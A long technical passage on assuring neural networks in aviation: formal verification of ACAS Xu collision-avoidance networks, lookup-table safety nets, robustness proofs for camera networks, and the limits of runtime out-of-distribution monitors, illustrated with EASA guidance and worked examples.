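1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. x₁ + x₂ therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does x₁ − x₂.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The difference lies between 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

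This bound is sound, since no output can fall outside it, but it is twice as wide as the true range because step 4 combines a first term that requires x₁ = 1.1 with a second term that requires x₁ = 0.9. With a limit of 0.3, the calculation fails to prove that the function is stable, even though it is.

Some shapes give tighter bounds by tracking the variables that terms share. A zonotope, for example, represents the inputs as x₁ = 1 + 0.1a and x₂ = 0.1b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The a's cancel in the subtraction and leave 0.2b, which is exact. The bounds loosen again when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, because a flat-sided shape must then enclose a bent line and includes extra points. This excess tends to grow from layer to layer.

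| Method | If it finds no violation | If a violation exists |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Violations are probably rare among inputs drawn in the same way | May find it |
| Complete solver | None exists, provided the solver finishes | Returns an example |
| Abstract interpretation | None exists, provided the bound is within the limit | Inconclusive |

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first solver of this logical kind built specifically for deep networks. Its developers used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Each property specifies a range of encounters and a condition that the outputs must meet within it. The third, for example, requires that the network's advice never be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

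Numalis, the MLEAP partner responsible for stability and robustness, checked the same ten properties with a newer tool, nnenum. According to EASA's report, seven of the properties, including the one about the oncoming intruder, hold for every network they apply to. The tool found 35 counterexamples to the second property and one each to the seventh and eighth.

The second property covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest penalty of the five advisories. In physical units, the counterexample EASA prints has an intruder about 59,000 feet away moving at 25 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second. The ACAS Xu standards only cover speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. An applicant could fairly dismiss the failure, because the property applies only to drones flying at 1,145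 feet per second or more. But the first property covers the same out-of-range speeds, so its proof has equally little value.

The counterexample to the seventh property is harder to dismiss. The drone's speed is within the standards and the intruder is directly above or below the drone, with plenty of vertical separation, yet the network advises a strong turn. The turn is unnecessary, which is a fault, though a less serious one than a collision.

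When nnenum finds a violation, it does not map which part of the region is unsafe, so an applicant can't tell where to switch to a backup. The ten properties also cover only part of the ODD. Numalis skipped a separate robustness test under LM-13 on the grounds that edge cases are safe if the whole domain is, but ten properties, three of them violated, do not show that the whole domain is safe. A proof about one advisory at one moment also does not show that two aircraft will stay apart for the next minute. Checking that requires an analysis in which simulated aircraft follow the network's advisories step by step, which researchers have done for simplified versions of the system.

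### From five inputs to a thousand pixels

Numalis also tested a small network that detects craters in 32 × 32 greyscale images from a space probe. Each pixel has 256 possible brightness levels. If every pixel can stay the same or move one level up or down, one image has 3¹⁰²⁴ possible versions, a number with 489 digits. Abstract interpretation covers all of them in one calculation. The table shows the share of 1,312 images for which Numalis proved that the network's answer could not change.

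| Change allowed in every pixel | Proved with zonotopes | Proved with a more precise shape |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 level | 86% | 92% |
| ±2 levels | 5% | 12% |

An image without a proof may still be stable. At ±2 levels, the more precise shape proved 85 more images stable than zonotopes did, so at least 85 of the images that zonotopes left unproved are stable. For the remaining 88% of images, it is not known whether the network is unstable or the method is too imprecise to prove stability.

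Numalis had more success when it modelled defects that occur in space. Radiation leaves a bright streak across a few pixels. Even when those pixels could take any brightness, the answer was provably stable for 50% of images. Lens reflections produce a halo that covers many more pixels, and the share fell to 33% for a change of ten brightness levels. In these tests, the number of affected pixels limited the proofs more than the size of the change. For streaks, the share was 68% for one of the two classes (crater and no crater) and 25% for the other, which Numalis took as a sign of poor training on the weaker class.

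A much larger network, a version of YOLOv5 with more than 21 million parameters, finds dents in photographs of aircraft. Numalis analysed 48 images, taking about half an hour for each, and changed only the pixels in and around each detected box. Every detection, correct or not, persisted under a change of one level. For larger changes, the bounds were too loose to be useful. To make the analysis feasible, Numalis had also replaced the network's activation function with a simpler one and retrained the network, whose score on one type of dent fell from 67% to 15%. A proof about the simplified network is no evidence about the original, so an applicant relying on the proof would have to use the simplified one.

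To assess robustness under LM-13, Numalis ran ordinary tests of the original network on 522 images. Blur, motion blur, noise and extra brightness each reduced accuracy sharply. The speech transcriber also performed poorly on unfamiliar accents. Its average word error rate was between 0.88 and 0.91 for speakers with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents, against a target of 0.10.

In a medical data set of heartbeats, stability analysis also helped uncover wrong labels on several of the examples with unstable answers.

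### What the verification competitions solve

Numalis finished its work in 2024, and the tools have improved since. An annual competition compares them on the same problems. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams entered the following year (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Teams earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

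The problems still include ACAS Xu, but also VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights, so size alone no longer prevents verification. The harder limit is the number of ReLUs that can switch between passing and blocking within the region under test. This number grows with the region. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, first computes bounds. If they are inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases and computes bounds for each. Twenty ReLUs that can switch can produce about a million cases, and forty can produce about a trillion. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

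Solving a problem also usually shows only whether the network is stable around one image. The time limits in a set may add up to six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes for each of 100 images. At that rate, one machine would take 66 days to cover the 26,500 test images needed to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point. An applicant could do this, but it would prove stability only around those images.

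Rounding has also caused a problem for the competition, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while computers round at every step. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it meets the limits with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on their reference software. That software also rounds, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge.

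An applicant can allow for rounding error on the aircraft by proving a tighter bound than the one required. If the outputs for two inputs must stay within 0.3 of each other, and the onboard outputs never differ from the exact ones by more than 0.001, it is enough to prove that the exact outputs stay within 0.298, because rounding adds at most 0.001 for each input. The applicant also needs to prove the limit on rounding error, and Valot and colleagues left that proof to future research for their weight estimator.

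### Storing every mistake

Christensen and colleagues avoid the need for such proofs by checking every answer in advance. They built what they call safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance:

1. They divide each table among several networks. HCAS has 40, each covering 53,792 combinations of distance and two angles. VCAS has nine, each covering 4,053,465 combinations of relative height, two vertical speeds and time.
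2. They train each network on every entry in its part of the table. There is no separate test set, because there are no unseen entries and memorising the table is the aim.
3. They run the frozen network on every entry and compare its advisory with the table's.
4. They store each entry that the network gets wrong, with the correct advisory, in a list of exceptions.
5. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest entry and checks the exceptions first. It runs the network only if the entry is not among them.

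The combined system is then correct at every entry, however poor the network is, because a poor network only makes the list longer. Christensen and colleagues compared 120 network designs to find the smallest combined system. They chose three hidden layers of 100 nodes for HCAS and five for VCAS. For comparison, the last row of the table below shows the size of a plain list that stores one byte per entry and uses no network.

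| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. The safety net returns only the advisory for the nearest entry, so it does not need the penalties, and the plain list would do the same job in less space. A more compact format for the exceptions would shrink the VCAS total to an estimated 20 MiB, less than the plain list needs.

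The networks could be more useful at full scale, where a plain list would be enormous. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion entries. If the networks still got 0.35% of them wrong and each exception took 13 bytes, the exceptions for 40 parts would need 2.2 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of the flight management computer. Christensen and colleagues present their reported sizes as a demonstration of the method, not as a forecast for the real system.

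The guarantee also holds only at the entries. Between them, the original system interpolates the scores, while the safety net rounds to the nearest entry. HCAS has entries at 48,000 and 56,000 feet. Suppose that "turn left" scores 0.6 at both distances, "clear of conflict" scores 0.1 at 48,000 feet and 0.9 at 56,000 feet, and both systems choose the option with the highest score. As an intruder approaches, the original system switches to "turn left" at 53,000 feet and the safety net switches at 52,000 feet. Two aircraft flying head-on at 200 feet per second each close that 1,000-foot difference in 2.5 seconds.

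A French design from 2021 did cover the space between entries. Its developers cut part of the ACAS Xu domain into 304,000 boxes and used abstract interpretation, with solvers as a fallback, to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net. This gives a stronger guarantee, but they checked only one time value and one pair of speeds.

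For LM-04, the safety net is better than any statistical bound, since the generalisation gap over the entries is exactly zero. Christensen and colleagues also count the sweep through all entries as evidence of stability under LM-12. This is less convincing, because two neighbouring entries can both be correct and have opposite advisories, and sensor noise can then make the rounded state alternate between them.

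The method depends on having few inputs and a known correct answer for each combination of their values. Camera images meet neither condition. Even at the small size of the crater images, there are 256¹⁰²⁴ possible images, and no table lists the correct answer for each.

### Proving the network or limiting its effect

A safety net makes the network's errors harmless without explaining them. Functions without a complete table could have a similar safeguard. For example, ordinary code could reject any position from the landing camera that differs from the navigation system's by more than 30 metres. The network could then shift the aircraft's estimated position by at most 30 metres, whatever the image. DO-178C already covers the code that enforces this limit.

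The limit is hard to choose. If it is so tight that every error within it is harmless, the camera adds little to what the navigation system already provides. If it is looser, the applicant still needs data and tests to show how often the network makes harmful errors within it. The limit also fails if the navigation system is wrong. The exceptions in a safety net avoid the compromise between a tight and a loose limit only because the right answer is known.

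Proof, by contrast, needs no second source of position and can reveal a flaw before flight, as it did with the needless strong turn. But it covers only properties that somebody has specified, and a stable network can still give the wrong output for every input. Vidot and colleagues therefore treat resistance to altered inputs as only part of the case that a function does what it should.

For a function like ACAS Xu, limiting the effect of wrong outputs is the better choice, because checking every answer is simpler and more complete than proving ten properties. For a network that processes camera images, the limit should come first, since it holds even for images nobody anticipated. Proofs can then support claims about small disturbances. Under EASA's rules, however, the limit does not entitle the network to a lower software level. A wrong collision advisory can be catastrophic, so EASA may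 reject the network even if the limit works perfectly, because it does not currently accept learned functions at Levels A and B.

### Altered pixels and real fog

Most of the proofs for images let every pixel vary independently by a small amount. Sensor noise is the closest physical equivalent, though an imperfect one. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, all 1,024 pixels of a crater image stay within ±4.4 levels 99% of the time. Numalis could prove stability for only 12% of images even at ±2. But random noise is almost never the worst case, so a network without a proof may still remain stable under noise. Testing with recorded noise is a more direct way to check.

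Fog changes pixels by larger amounts but in a coordinated way. A simple model is

new brightness = t × old brightness + (1 − t) × A

where t is the share of light that gets through and A is the brightness of the fog itself. With t = 0.9 and A = 200, a dark pixel goes from 40 to 56 and a bright one from 220 to 218. A proof that lets each pixel vary by two levels does not cover this thin haze. Widening the range to 16 levels would cover it, but would also include countless images that no weather could produce, and the proof would almost certainly fail because of them.

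A better approach is to put the fog formula in front of the network as an extra layer. The image stays fixed and the only input is t, which varies between 0.9 and 1, so the tool has to cover one number instead of a thousand. Real fog thickens with distance, so t should differ from pixel to pixel, but a developer who renders the scene knows the distances. How well the proof applies to real fog depends on how accurate the formula is, so somebody has to check the formula against photographs.

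Other conditions need their own models. Glare can drive a whole patch of pixels to maximum brightness and erase what was there. Numalis's halos are a mild version of this. Dirt can sit anywhere on the lens, so a proof would have to cover each position and size. A raindrop bends light and moves parts of the image, so no limit on brightness describes it well. For these conditions, real or carefully simulated images are better evidence than any current proof. For example, the simplified version of the dent detector was provably stable when pixels changed by one level, but the original lost much of its accuracy with ordinary blur.

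Severe conditions also change the correct output. When fog completely hides the runway, a detector that keeps reporting its corners misleads the crew, even if the detector's output is stable. A robustness requirement must therefore specify when the detector should stop giving an answer.

### Checking one output at a time

The methods so far examine the network before flight. In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) propose checking each output as the network produces it. Their program makes many slightly altered copies of the input and counts how many receive the same label as the original. It accepts the output if the count exceeds a threshold and otherwise flags it for a human expert. The developers set the threshold in advance using genuine images and deliberately attacked ones. The check should catch attacks because an attack usually finds a small pocket of wrong answers, and copies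 just outside the pocket get a different label.

The check treats the network as a black box, so it works with networks too large to verify by proof. But it multiplies the computing time by the number of copies, and a pilot on final approach cannot examine flagged images. It also relies on wrong answers varying from copy to copy. If a detector mistakes a motorway for a runway, it will probably make the same mistake on nearly every copy, and the program will accept the result.

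## Detecting inputs unlike the training data: aircraft camera monitors

A monitor can compare an image with the network's training data and reject the network's output if the two differ too much. Repeating the network's calculation on altered copies of the image does not catch a mistake that the network makes on every copy. EASA asks for detection of unfamiliar inputs under objective DA-02 of its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. In the guidance's advice on safety assessment, EASA suggests a discriminator, a program that tells unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, as one possible technique for images. Two projects show what such detection could involve for an aircraft camera: Daedalean's detector of nearby air traffic and a drone that the German Aerospace Center used to rehearse the landing of an air taxi.

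### What the two systems do after an alarm

Collision-avoidance equipment usually relies on other aircraft to carry a matching device. Daedalean's system uses a camera to find aircraft that do not, and Cima and colleagues describe it as a supplement to the existing equipment:

1. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel images.
2. Ordinary software masks out any visible parts of the aircraft itself, adjusts the image to a fixed brightness and contrast, and cuts it into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels.
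3. A neural network draws a box around each flying object in a tile and gives it a category and a confidence value.
4. Ordinary software links the boxes from successive frames into tracks. It can extend a track through frames in which the network misses the object.
5. The system sends out the tracks and a status signal, for example once a second.

The system is meant for daylight and good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground. Below that height it suppresses its output and reports this through the status signal. Cima and colleagues propose monitoring operating parameters such as speed and location, simple image properties such as brightness and contrast, and the output of a program trained to recognise unfamiliar images. If the system becomes unavailable, it warns the pilots, who then search for traffic by eye. On an autonomous aircraft, another system would have to restore the safety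 margin, which is much harder.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a German Aerospace Center drone whose neural network detects people on the landing site in images from a downward-facing camera. One monitor uses position and motion sensors to check that the drone is within its operational design domain: 20 to 50 metres above the ground, no faster than 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10° of vertical, and inside a permitted area. Another monitor computes the brightness, saturation and entropy of each image, and the share of its pixels that lie on edges. A "safety switch" treats the network's bounding boxes as trustworthy only if neither monitor raises an alarm.

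This ODD is narrower than the drone's operational domain, EASA's term for the conditions in which the whole system is meant to work. The drone may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, so it can be flying normally while outside the detector's limits. After an alarm, a warning light comes on and a counter shows how many images the monitor has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The operator can still watch the video and look for people. Torens and colleagues propose disabling the automated landing at this point and handing control to a pilot, but they had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot.

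### Three checks that can disagree

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, classify monitors by what they check. An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the stated limits. An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor tries to predict whether the output is wrong, which it can only do indirectly because nobody knows the correct output in flight. The table uses invented results for the drone to show how the three monitors can disagree.

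| Situation | Conditions inside the ODD? | Image like the training data? | Output right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image from 40 m, one person missed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blurred image from 40 m, everyone found | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear image from 52 m, everyone found | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dim image from 80 m, nobody found | No | No | No |

In the first case, the checks on conditions and on the image both pass, and the drone could land on someone.

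Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of a network's errors a perfect OOD detector would miss. They could simulate such a detector because they knew where each test image came from. They tested two network designs on familiar images combined with 27 sets of OOD images. When the OOD images showed kinds of object that the network had no category for, every output on them was wrong, and the detector caught them all. It still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made errors on familiar images.

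In flight, an OOD detector would probably miss a far larger share of the network's errors, because OOD images are much rarer there than in these tests. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is OOD and the network errs on 1% of familiar frames. Then 10,000 frames contain about 100 errors on familiar frames and at most one on an OOD frame, so even a perfect OOD detector would catch at most about 1% of the errors.

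A monitor can also reject correct outputs. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of their test images, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all of these images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

Dario and colleagues reserve the name "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input. If a monitor uses values from inside the network, an alarm could come from a strange image or from the network processing an ordinary one poorly. Most published "OOD scores" use such values. An applicant could therefore offer them under EXP-06 and EXP-07, EASA's objectives for monitoring outputs and confidence, but for DA-02 would need to show separately that they detect OOD inputs.

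### Five ways to score an image

The oldest of the common scores uses the network's own confidence. A network that sorts objects into n categories first computes a raw value vᵢ for each. The softmax function converts these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / [exp(v₁) + … + exp(vₙ)]

The OOD score is 1 minus the largest pᵢ, so low confidence counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Cima and colleagues warn that a confidence value makes sense only for familiar inputs. Even for familiar inputs, it may be wrong. If a network is 70% confident in each of a thousand answers, about 700 should be correct, but modern networks often fail this test until developers rescale their confidence.

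Softmax also discards information. Raw values of (10, 5, 5) and (2, −3, −3) both give a top confidence of 98.7%, because only the differences between them matter. The energy score keeps their overall level:

E = −log[exp(v₁) + … + exp(vₙ)]

The energy is −10.0 for the first image and −2.0 for the second. A higher energy means the network found less evidence for any category, so the monitor would treat the second image as more suspicious.

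Other scores measure distance. Each image produces a list of numbers z in one of the network's later layers, called its features. The Mahalanobis distance compares z with the average μ of the training features:

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An image with the values (1.5, 1.5) has a distance of 1.5, while one with (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 6.7. Each value is within its normal range, but the second pair is a very unusual combination. Torens and colleagues apply the same formula to their four image properties instead of network features.

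A single average works badly if the training data form separate groups. For example, images over sea and over forest may lie far apart, and a strange image halfway between them would then be close to the average. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this by using the distance from z to the k-th closest training example:

d = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

However, it needs more memory. Storing 512 features for each of 100,000 training images takes about 200 megabytes, and a simple search compares every new frame with all 100,000.

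The fifth score uses an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. Developers train it on the same images as the detector, so it should rebuild unfamiliar images poorly. The score is the reconstruction error:

r = ‖x − decode(encode(x))‖²

This sum covers every pixel, and a tile from the traffic detector consists of 786,432 numbers, so an unfamiliar drone that occupies ten pixels adds very little to the total. A plain grey image of thick fog may be easy to rebuild, which would keep the sum low.

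All these methods reduce an image to a few numbers. Cima and colleagues point out that if these numbers do not fit the training data, the images do not fit either, but images can also fail to fit when their numbers do. For example, randomly shuffling all the pixels of an image from the drone would leave its brightness, saturation and entropy exactly the same, and only the edge measure could change.

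Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that uncertainty and distance between features are different properties from being out-of-distribution. Monitors that use them therefore make errors that no tuning can remove. For instance, a distant speck that could be a bird or a drone makes the network uncertain even if the training data contain thousands of such specks. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data and combinations of scores do not solve this problem, and that models of the image distribution itself have other fundamental limits.

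### Setting a threshold, and what AUROC measures

The developer chooses a threshold at which a score raises an alarm. A simple method is to score 1,000 ordinary images not used in training, sort the scores, and set the threshold at the 950th, so that about 5% of ordinary images will raise a false alarm. Torens and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve to the distribution of each image property in the training data and reject values in the tails. They describe the cutoff as a trade-off, because a stricter monitor should leave fewer errors but makes the detector unavailable more often.

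Choosing the threshold this way requires no OOD images, but measuring what share of OOD images it catches requires a set of them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold selection, avoids defining OOD and evaluates a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs.

Researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of ordinary images rejected at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. If four ordinary images score 1, 2, 3 and 6 and three OOD images score 4, 5 and 7, the OOD image has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

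A monitor with an AUROC close to 1 may still perform poorly at the thresholds an aircraft could use. Suppose the scores for ordinary frames and OOD frames follow bell curves of equal width. A monitor that catches 95% of OOD frames and rejects 5% of ordinary ones then has an AUROC of 0.99. If the developer raises the threshold until only one ordinary frame in a million causes an alarm, the monitor catches only 7% of OOD frames. At 30 frames a second, that alarm rate is about one false alarm every nine hours.

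### Tape on the lens and frost in the image

Torens and colleagues flew the drone twelve times over an airfield, with mannequins in place of people, and deliberately flew it outside the ODD on several of the flights. They labelled 587 of the images by hand. Across all the labelled images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its boxes were correct. For images inside the ODD, the figures were 87% and 96%.

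This shows that the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle matter, but the size of the improvement depends on which flights were chosen. Some flights were at 80 metres or had the camera tilted by 45°, far outside the ODD. The detector also misses 13% of people inside its ODD, so it is not ready to confirm that a landing site is clear of people.

For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Altitude, speed and angle were all within limits, so they would not have triggered the ODD monitor. Brightness, saturation and entropy also stayed roughly normal. But the edge measure never exceeded 0.01, whereas it was at least 0.1 in all the other images. A threshold between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly, but three layers of tape are an obvious fault, so this was an easy test.

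Dario and colleagues tested subtler changes. They trained a small runway detector on LARD images inside the ODD, then tested it on 2,212 rendered images of 79 other runways and on versions of those images altered in five ways, each at three strengths. Their OOD monitor uses the drone's four image properties. The percentages below come from their published results. A monitor that rejected images at random would have roughly equal values in the last two columns.

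| Test images | Images with a detector error | Share of errors that the OOD monitor rejects | Share of correct outputs that it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Mild fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Mild defocus | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% |

The monitor either rejects almost everything or does about as well as chance at separating errors from correct outputs. Frosted blur is the worrying case because it nearly doubles the detector's errors but barely changes the share of images the monitor rejects. Noise triggers the monitor even when the detector performs well. Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection acceptable for conditions that are rare in service. That is reasonable for severe fog, but the monitor also rejects almost a fifth of the unaltered images,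 probably because the 22 runways in the training set do not represent the 79 in the test set.

Dario and colleagues also tried an ODD monitor and a last-layer monitor, which rejects a detection if values in the network's last layer fall outside the ranges seen for correct detections in training. (Guérin and colleagues found that such a monitor catches 77% of errors when the ranges exclude the network's mistakes, up from 75% when they include them.) On unaltered images, the last-layer monitor rejected 20% of errors and 8% of correct outputs, which is better than chance. But under severe noise, the detector failed on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those failures.

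With all three monitors running, the system rejected 41% of the unaltered images, and the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. A better detector and better scores may work much better, but *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for designing and comparing monitors, still requires tuning for each network because accuracy varies with the kind of OOD data.

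### One real alarm in 530

Even a monitor far better than these has a problem with rare events. Suppose that it catches 95% of OOD frames and rejects 5% of ordinary ones, and that one frame in 10,000 is OOD. Out of 10,000 frames, it raises 0.95 real alarms on average and 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 500) ≈ 0.0019,

or about one in 530. At 30 frames a second, there are 1.5 false alarms every second. No crew could respond to them, and pilots would soon ignore the warning light.

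Checking each tile of an image separately makes false alarms more likely. Cima and colleagues recommend measuring brightness and contrast locally, because glare may blind the camera in one part of the sky while the image as a whole looks normal. A 12-megapixel image needs about 54 tiles. If each tile had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 94% of ordinary frames would contain at least one.

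Torens and colleagues ask whether a learned function should be allowed to resume after an alarm. If it must stay off and false alarms occur independently, the example monitor has a 79% chance of shutting the function off within the first second of flight. If it may resume immediately, the aircraft could switch between the detector and its backup many times a minute.

### Combining frames

Requiring several alarms within a short time seems to solve the problem. For example, the system could warn the crew only if at least six frames in a block of ten are suspicious. If each ordinary frame has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an ordinary block has a 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a false warning, which amounts to one every 34 hours. If an unfamiliar scene fills a whole block, the system would detect it 99.99% of the time. If one block in 10,000 is unfamiliar, 97% of the warnings would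 be real. Waiting for ten frames takes only a third of a second.

Real frames are not independent, though. Like the detector's own errors, false alarms can last as long as the conditions that cause them. A harmless but unusual scene, such as a field of solar panels, can set off the monitor in every frame for ten seconds. If such scenes cause a fifth of all false alarms, they affect one ordinary block in a hundred. The crew then gets a false warning every 33 seconds on average, and only about one warning in a hundred is real. Stricter voting doesn't help, because the monitor flags all ten frames.

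The monitor can also miss an OOD input in frame after frame. If a 95% catch rate means that the monitor misses 5% of frames at random, combining frames will catch nearly every unfamiliar scene. But if 5% of unfamiliar scenes never set off the monitor, the rate stays at 95% however many frames the system combines. A developer can tell which is true only by testing on whole sequences. Combining frames removes flicker from sensor noise and similar causes, but the developer needs more training data to handle harmless oddities, and a different score or another sensor to detect scenes the monitor always misses.

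### What credit a monitor can earn

A monitor that works reduces the severity of a failure, because the crew or another system knows not to rely on the detector. Cima and colleagues classify the loss of the traffic detector as follows:

| Situation | Loss reported | Loss not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot aboard, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Major |
| Pilot aboard, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
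| Autonomous, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Autonomous, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

Reporting the loss improves the classification by at least one step in every row. But if a false alarm makes an autonomous aircraft shut down a working detector while another aircraft approaches, the result is the same as a reported loss, which is classified as hazardous in the last row.

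The safety assessment needs the rate of errors that cause no alarm:

undetected error rate = P(error) × P(no alarm, given an error)

Suppose the detector fails to find another aircraft in one encounter in 1,000, and its monitor catches 95% of OOD images. The undetected error rate depends on how often the monitor misses the detector's errors, which these figures don't measure. Multiplying 10⁻³ by 5% to get a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ would be a mistake, because the 5% is the share of OOD images that the monitor misses.

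If half of the detector's errors occur in strange light and half in ordinary-looking scenes, the monitor misses 5% of the errors in strange light and about 95% of the others, because it rejects only 5% of ordinary images. It therefore misses half of all errors, and the undetected error rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the claimed figure.

The monitor's misses depend on the detector's errors because both use the same image, and often the same training data and features. Cima and colleagues show an image where a helicopter fills a single pixel, which leaves the detector almost nothing to detect and gives the monitor no sign of anything unusual. If the network converts a strange object into features typical of a cloud, the detector will ignore the object and a monitor that uses those features will treat it as familiar. In the tests with medium frosted blur, the OOD monitor accepted 85% of the images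 on which the detector made errors and 78% of the others.

Measuring the right probability requires a sample of errors, and a good detector makes few. If it makes one error in 1,000 encounters, collecting 100 errors takes about 100,000 encounters. Developers can produce errors faster by adding fog or noise to images, but the measured probability then applies only to those disturbances.

EASA expects applicants to use conservative estimates when a safety assessment needs failure probabilities, and assuming independence without evidence would not be conservative. Adding a monitor also does not justify a lower assurance level for the network. Cima and colleagues want a high level for the network, its tracking software and its OOD monitor together. They cite an automated taxiing system whose developers used an autoencoder to flag unfamiliar images but did not trust it to enforce safety. Running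 the detector and its monitor on the same computer would weaken the case further, since one hardware fault could stop both. Torens and colleagues left such hardware questions out of their flight tests.

### Nobody can sample every unfamiliar input

Every catch rate depends on the OOD examples chosen for the test. The tape test shows that the drone's edge measure can detect one kind of blur, but it gives little evidence about whether the measure would detect a cracked lens or a swarm of insects. There is no complete list of unfamiliar inputs from which to draw a fair sample, so a catch rate for all of them has no clear meaning. Guérin and colleagues add that even the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is a matter of judgement.

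An applicant can respond by claiming less for the monitor. For example, it might claim credit only for detecting blur at least as strong as three layers of tape. The safety assessment then assumes that the monitor misses every error outside the claimed conditions. The assessment therefore relies again on the detector's total error rate, but the objection is weaker there. A large, representative sample of real flights contains unfamiliar scenes, including ones nobody thought of, about as often as they occur in service. Testing the detector on such a sample can show that these scenes together rarely cause errors. The test cannot cover scenes too rare to appear in the sample, or new ones such as a type of drone that enters service a year later.

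A strange image cannot affect monitors that check the ODD using sensor readings such as altitude or speed. Dario and colleagues note that developers can verify and certify the simple rules that these monitors use. In flight, the rules cover only listed parameters for which the aircraft has a sensor. The runway monitor, for example, checked position and attitude but had no data on weather. The domain that Christensen and colleagues derive from recorded flights can improve the rules by giving a gradual score, so that the crew gets a warning before the aircraft leaves familiar conditions, although these conditions are not always safe.

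The remaining option is a safe fallback. EASA expects the system to stay safe when inputs fall outside the ODD, either because other functions take over or because people respond to alerts and follow procedures. The drone, for example, could hover or choose another landing site. Cima and colleagues warn that a safe response can be the hardest part to design, because an aircraft that brakes to a stop may block a runway. They add that a monitor complex enough to recognise every dangerous scene would need as much assurance as the detector, and that the effort might be better spent on the detector.

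A fallback that starts only after an alarm makes false alarms tolerable but does not help when the monitor misses an error. A backup that is always active is stronger. ACAS Xu's safety nets work this way, checking every state against a list of known mistakes. For Daedalean's traffic detector, the permanent backup is a pilot looking out of the window, and the hazard classification rests on the assumption that pilots stay as alert with the system as they were without it. That assumption needs separate evidence, because pilots have a reason to look outside less often when the detector is nearly always right.

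## Checking what a landing network relies on

A network can place the runway corners accurately in every familiar image and still rely on something other than the runway. Suppose that at nearly all the airports in a data set, a taxiway joins the runway beside the threshold. A network could learn to place the near corners next to the taxiway, and it would be accurate until the aircraft approached an airport with a different layout. Testing on new airports would not expose this shortcut if most of them had the same layout.

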